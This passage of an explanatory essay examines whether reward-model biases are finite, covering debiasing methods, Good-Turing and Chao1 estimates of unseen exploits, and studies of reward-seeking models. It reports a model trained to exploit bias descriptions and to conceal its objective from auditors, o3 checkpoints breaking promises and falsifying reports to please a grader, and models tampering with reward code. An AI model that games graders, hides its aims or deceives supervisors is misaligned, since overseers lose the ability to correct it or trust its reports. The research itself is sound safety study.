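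Predicting a rater's existing choices well does not rule out further exploits, as the spread of lists in the outputs of Eisenstein and colleagues' policies showed. If no answer in the comparisons has triple spaces, a catalogue of biases that omits them loses no accuracy, yet a policy could still exploit them.

### Which biases survive the easy fixes

Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether their activation method, which removes a single direction, corrects them. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, each activation $h$ becomes

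$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along that direction can affect the score. Fein and colleagues classify biases about length, hedging and answer position as removable in this way. For the older DeBERTa model, the correction cut the correlation between length and reward on a broad set of answers from 0.61 to 0.07. Results for position bias were less consistent, with a clear improvement in three of the five reward models.

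Sycophancy and preferences for particular models' writing styles persisted after the correction. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own and added a suggestion from the user. The four newer reward models still favoured agreeing with wrong suggestions 24 to 58% of the time, and with correct ones 84 to 99.6% of the time. A single direction cannot separate the two tendencies, because agreement is good only when the user is right.

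If developers fix the removable biases first, most of those left will be entangled with quality. Suppose a reward model has 20 biases and simple corrections work on 12. Developers would report a series of successes and then very few, which could look as if the biases had run out when eight remained. A falling number of successful fixes is therefore weak evidence for the finite view.

Fein and colleagues describe this distinction as empirical, however, and it can change with the reward model and the examples that define the direction. A bias that resists this correction may respond to a different one. For example, Beigi and colleagues' Auditor kept sycophancy close to its starting rate.

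Simple biases aren't always easy to remove either. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found neurons whose activity tracked five surface features and held each neuron's activity at its median. They changed less than 2% of the neurons in two reward models, mostly in the early layers. One model's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, but fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different biases interfere with one another.

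### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

Ecologists use statistical methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and researchers could try the same methods on kinds of exploit. Suppose they collect 100 exploitative answers and sort them into 20 kinds. Eight kinds appear once, four appear twice and the rest appear more often.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next exploitative answer will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once, $f_1$, by the number of answers, $n$:

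$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{8}{100} = 8\%$$

The reasoning is that if the researchers set aside each of the 100 answers in turn, the other 99 would include another of the same kind in 92 cases but not in the other eight.

A second method, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. It starts from the number observed, $S$, and adds an estimate of the unseen ones based on the rarest kinds in the sample, with $f_2$ the number seen twice:

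$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 20 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 4} = 28$$

This is a cautious estimate, because there could be many kinds too rare to leave any trace in the sample. If exactly eight kinds are unseen and they are equally common, each accounts for about 1% of exploitative answers. Another 100 answers would then reveal about five of them, and the next 100 about two more. The count would rise from 20 to 25 to 27, flattening as expected if the number of kinds is finite. The count would not measure how much harm each kind does.

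### Why the estimate breaks down

The first problem is that the count depends on how finely someone sorts the answers. Someone who sorted the same 100 answers more finely might find 70 kinds, with 50 seen once and 12 seen twice. The chance that the next answer would be a new kind would then be 50%, and the estimated total would be about 174. Someone who sorted more broadly might fit the eight one-off answers into existing kinds and conclude that nothing was left to find.

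It is also unclear how many biases Wang and colleagues found. Three of their edits add a fabricated quotation, a suggestion of professional help, or a list of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. In most of the published examples of these three, the edit adds a sentence to a bare refusal or non-answer. The results could reflect three biases, or one preference for saying something more after declining. The same doubt applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' three broad types of verifier error.

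It can also be unclear whether a feature is an exploit at all. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so a spurious feature may look the same as a relevant one. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not resolve this.

Another problem is that raters differ and change over time. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Within Community Alignment, raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An estimate based on one group may therefore be wrong for another. It may also go out of date. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, became harsher over time.

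The most serious problem is that both methods assume each answer is a random draw from a fixed population, whereas training favours whichever exploit earns the most reward. Their estimates of what remains to be found can therefore be lowest when optimization has been strongest. Suppose all 100 answers from a heavily trained policy open with the same compliment. No kind of exploit appears exactly once, so both methods imply that there is nothing left to find. Once the compliment stops earning reward, the policy may shift to an exploit that was absent from the sample.

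A fix can also make an existing exploit more common, as happened with confidence in the three-feature example. An exploit too rare to appear in the first 100 answers might then be frequent in the next 100, and the discovery curve would jump even if the set of biases were finite. If a policy can adapt to a description of its grader, each new grader may lead to new exploits, however many were found before.

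Neither Wang and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues plot the number of distinct rater exploits against the amount of search. Wang and colleagues did compare three search methods, each limited to 320 candidates. Five rounds of refinement did best, followed by three rounds and then a single large batch, so the rate of discovery depends partly on the method, though they ran each version only once. Wolf and colleagues tracked only the size of overoptimization from round to round.

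To produce a useful curve, researchers would need to define the kinds of exploit in advance and keep the raters' standards constant. After each fix, they would train several new policies from the same starting model to the same KL divergence, then record the new kinds of exploit and how much each one reduced the true reward. New kinds might keep appearing while the total loss of true reward shrank towards zero, in which case the search would be endless but developers could eventually ignore new exploits safely.

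## Models that learn what the grader wants

The strongest case for an open-ended search rests on what training teaches a policy, not on how many biases raters have. The policy might learn separate habits, such as writing lists and praising the user, or one general rule, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The grader can be a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests. A policy that followed the general rule, a behavior researchers call reward-seeking, would not need a stock of habits. After each fix, it could use what it had learned about the corrected grader to find a new exploit.

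### Chance errors and targeted errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, nobody has to aim at the errors. If a score is the sum of quality and chance error, picking the highest scores also picks the answers whose errors were most flattering. When quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent, have mean zero and follow bell curves, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

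$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With variances of 1 and 0.25, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, and the other 0.4 is error. Suppose the error comes from 20 independent biases of equal size. Removing one of them lowers the expected error from 0.40 to 0.38, and each further fix lowers it again, as the finite view predicts.

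In the adversarial variant, the policy models the score and targets its errors. Suppose it can identify all 20 biases but exploit only one per answer. Removing the bias it uses doesn't lower its score, because it can switch to another that raises the score just as much. After each fix, the developer sees a new exploit as large as the last, until all 20 biases are removed.

Even this policy would run out of exploits after 20 fixes, because knowing about the grader's errors doesn't add new ones. Reward-seeking helps a model find errors faster, but the model can keep finding them indefinitely only if the grader always has more. That is most plausible where raters can't check an answer's claims.

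Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in the 2010s when he described the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy". If developers forbid one strategy but leave in place the goal that made it attractive, an optimizer will choose the closest strategy that the ban does not cover. For example, a system meant to make people happy but forbidden to give them heroin might look for another drug.

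Ordinary selection can produce this pattern without any model of the grader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a starting model's answers are flattering and score 1, 1% are falsely confident and score 0.9, and the rest score 0. Under the exact solution from the first section with $\beta = 0.1$, 96% of answers are flattering and 4% are falsely confident. If a penalty then lowers flattery's score to 0, the falsely confident share rises to 99%.

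The switch is possible only because the starting model already wrote some falsely confident answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this limit in a simulation, where a trait that correlates with high reward cannot spread if no answer displays it. For the same reason, ordinary training might never produce the triple spaces from the previous section, but a reward-seeking model that had read about them could start using them at once.

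### A model trained to exploit any bias it had read about

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this, built by researchers at Anthropic. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong, and a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained a language model on mock research abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other synthetic documents that described these biases as real.

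Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They held out the other five. The example answers left out any case where a held-out bias could have applied, and the simulated reward model gave no credit for exploiting one.

The documents alone made little difference, since after reading them the model exploited the biases about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Training on the 47 biases made the model exploit them far more often. It also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although training had not rewarded it for doing so.

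The model even adopted biases it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, it received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on a new solar panel, it put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. Marks and colleagues compared these results with results from prompts that attributed the preference to someone other than a reward model, to check that the model was not copying any preference it read about. The difference between the two sets of results grew during training.

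Fixing a single bias would do little against such a model. If developers stopped rewarding chocolate in recipes, they would remove one of its 52 habits, and the model could add another as soon as it encountered a description of one.

Questioning the model may not reveal the problem either. One of the 47 biases was a supposed dislike of answers that admit to being shaped by flawed rewards, so the model learned to hide what it was doing. Four teams then audited it without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to the model and its training data, and they found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

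Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the same documents about 52 biases but counted 51 in the later training, where they trained on 46 and held out five. They also replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, pairing answers that exploited many biases with answers that exploited few. The model exploited the held-out biases too. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalize this way, so comparing better-rewarded answers with worse ones seems to matter. Marks and Treutlein took part in both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

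In both experiments, the researchers deliberately trained the disposition into the model. They told it what reward models score highly, then rewarded it for acting on dozens of these claims. Ordinary raters provide no such list. The results show that a language model can learn the general rule and apply it to new cases, but they don't show that RLHF normally teaches it.

### What the grader wants, during a real training run

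Testing whether ordinary training moves models in this direction requires separating two motives that usually lead to the same answer. For example, a model that writes correct code may be trying to help the user or to pass the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

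They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

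If the first copy uses the feature in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because a model that learns only the grader's preferences might assume that users share them. Models did assume this in trials with a single set of preferences.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports results for three matters of coding style across 14 tests. Later checkpoints favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little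 when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

The clearest result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
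|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences under both sets of documents. It had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of them, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying official reports.

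Results for other models vary. On the feature about building lists, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, favored the grader by 33 points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests favored it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the figures were 2 and 15. The effect did not replicate when vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a training-course project, so it carries less weight than the larger study, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more reward-seeking.

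### Why varied training could favor a general strategy

Many habits can raise a reward, so a theory has to explain why training would pick the general rule over a collection of local tricks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. For the exact solution from the first section, with $t = 1/\beta$ as the strength of training, the equation takes a simple form:

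$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$$

Here $z$ measures how strongly an answer displays a trait. The trait becomes more common as long as answers that display it receive above-average reward, even if they are rewarded for something else. If no answer displays the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

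To see why, suppose each training environment has its own trick that raises the reward, and about 100 in every thousand answers use it. About one in a thousand instead comes from reasoning about the grader, which raises the reward just as much and works in every environment. Suppose also that a strategy's odds relative to ordinary answers are multiplied by 2.7 for every thousand training episodes in which it raises the reward.

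If all 10,000 episodes take place in one environment, both strategies grow equally fast and the local trick stays 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If the episodes cover ten environments, each local trick works in only 1,000 episodes, while reasoning about the grader works in all 10,000. The odds are then about 0.27 to one for a local trick in its own environment and 21 to one for reasoning about the grader, which makes the general strategy about 80 times as common.

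*Physics of RL*, an essay with a similar toy model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even from a very low starting probability. Both calculations assume that what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, training on one form of cheating increased another, which suggests that this sometimes happens in language models.

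*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tests the carry-over directly, though with a tiny model and wrong answers instead of strategies. The model learned 64 multiplication problems with an automatic checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one.

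This happens because training on any problem adjusts the same parameters. When the checker accepts an error on one problem, that error becomes more likely on all of them, and a rejection makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

At every learning rate where training was stable, errors that worked widely ended up more common than errors that worked narrowly. It was less certain whether they also became more common than before training. In the main test of the error that worked everywhere, the final share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With a higher learning rate, this share rose during training in all ten.

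If the same mechanism applies to rater exploits, a developer who adds varied training tasks to weaken local habits could strengthen reward-seeking. The local habits would fade because each works on only a few tasks, and complaints about them might fall too. This prediction comes from theory and small models, and it depends on the starting model sometimes reasoning about its grader. Early and late o3 checkpoints both did so, writing about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

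### From automatic graders to human raters

One objection to the o3 results is that the researchers implanted the beliefs, and a model might treat knowledge from ordinary training differently. The documents they used were false, and some made implausible claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop. The researchers also left out two standard steps that keep models from bringing up implanted beliefs too readily.

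Some evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on instilled beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But awareness doesn't establish reward-seeking, since a model can represent its grader and still do what the user asked.

A more serious objection, where rater exploits are concerned, is that much of this training uses automatic graders. A program that tests code applies fixed rules that a model with access to the right files can sometimes read, whereas human raters disagree with one another and have no script for it to read. The full paper on o3 limits its claims to the coding tasks it tested, and notes that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on simple habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. The padding and flattery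 described in earlier sections could therefore come entirely from ordinary selection.

But the difference between the two settings may be shrinking. Developers increasingly use language models with written rubrics to judge style and helpfulness, and some publish the rules. A reward-seeking model could use a published rule such as Moonshot's, which forbids opening with praise. A direct test would apply the contrastive method to a chat model at several stages of RLHF, using documents about what human raters like instead of what a code grader rewards.

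Researchers also disagree about how coherent the tendency is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives that includes reward-seeking. Its essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior, such as writing the expected test results into a program, as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Another Redwood essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, calls it "far from certain" that such motives will arise.

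Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is more alarmed and has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One of his concerns is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models may learn to game the grading. The o3 results support the concern about gaming, at least for coding tasks. Whether this could lead to a takeover also depends on what such models could and would do outside training, which these experiments did not measure.

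### Whether one fix could remove them all

A general disposition could also support the finite view. If many exploits come from one rule, developers might remove them all by removing the rule, however many exploits it could have produced. This resembles the argument that the defect is bounded, except that the single defect is in the policy instead of the reward model.

The open replication provides tentative evidence that such a target exists. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which were trained exploits. The feature also responded to the documents about reward models. However, it responded to other things too, including chemistry terms, and the researchers did not test whether switching it off would stop the exploits.

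Earlier work tried the reverse, removing the mild exploits to see whether the serious ones also disappeared. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained Anthropic models on a series of tasks increasingly easy to abuse. In the early tasks, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or flattering the user's work. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In the final test, which was not used for training, the model could access the code that calculated its reward.

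After the whole series, the model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, compared with none of 100,000 for a model that had not been through the series. Further training to stop the model from flattering users in the early tasks made tampering with the reward less common but did not eliminate it.

The drop suggests that flattery and tampering had a partly shared cause, and the remaining cases suggest that correcting the flattery did not remove that cause entirely. Both conclusions are tentative, because tampering was rare to begin with and the researchers designed the tasks to encourage misconduct. The models are also several generations old.

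Reward-seeking may be harder to remove from a model that can tell when it is being graded. When the model is being graded and the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeking policy and a well-behaved one give the same answers, so training has nothing to penalize. If the reward-seeking policy does misbehave and is penalized, it may only learn more about what that grader checks. The full o3 paper cites earlier work in which training against covert misbehavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

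Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from an exploit. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, so an exploit no longer violates their instructions. The exploit still earns reward, but it gives the model less practice at putting the grader ahead of the people it works for. The o3 researchers call this a partial remedy because models trained this way can still generalize badly.
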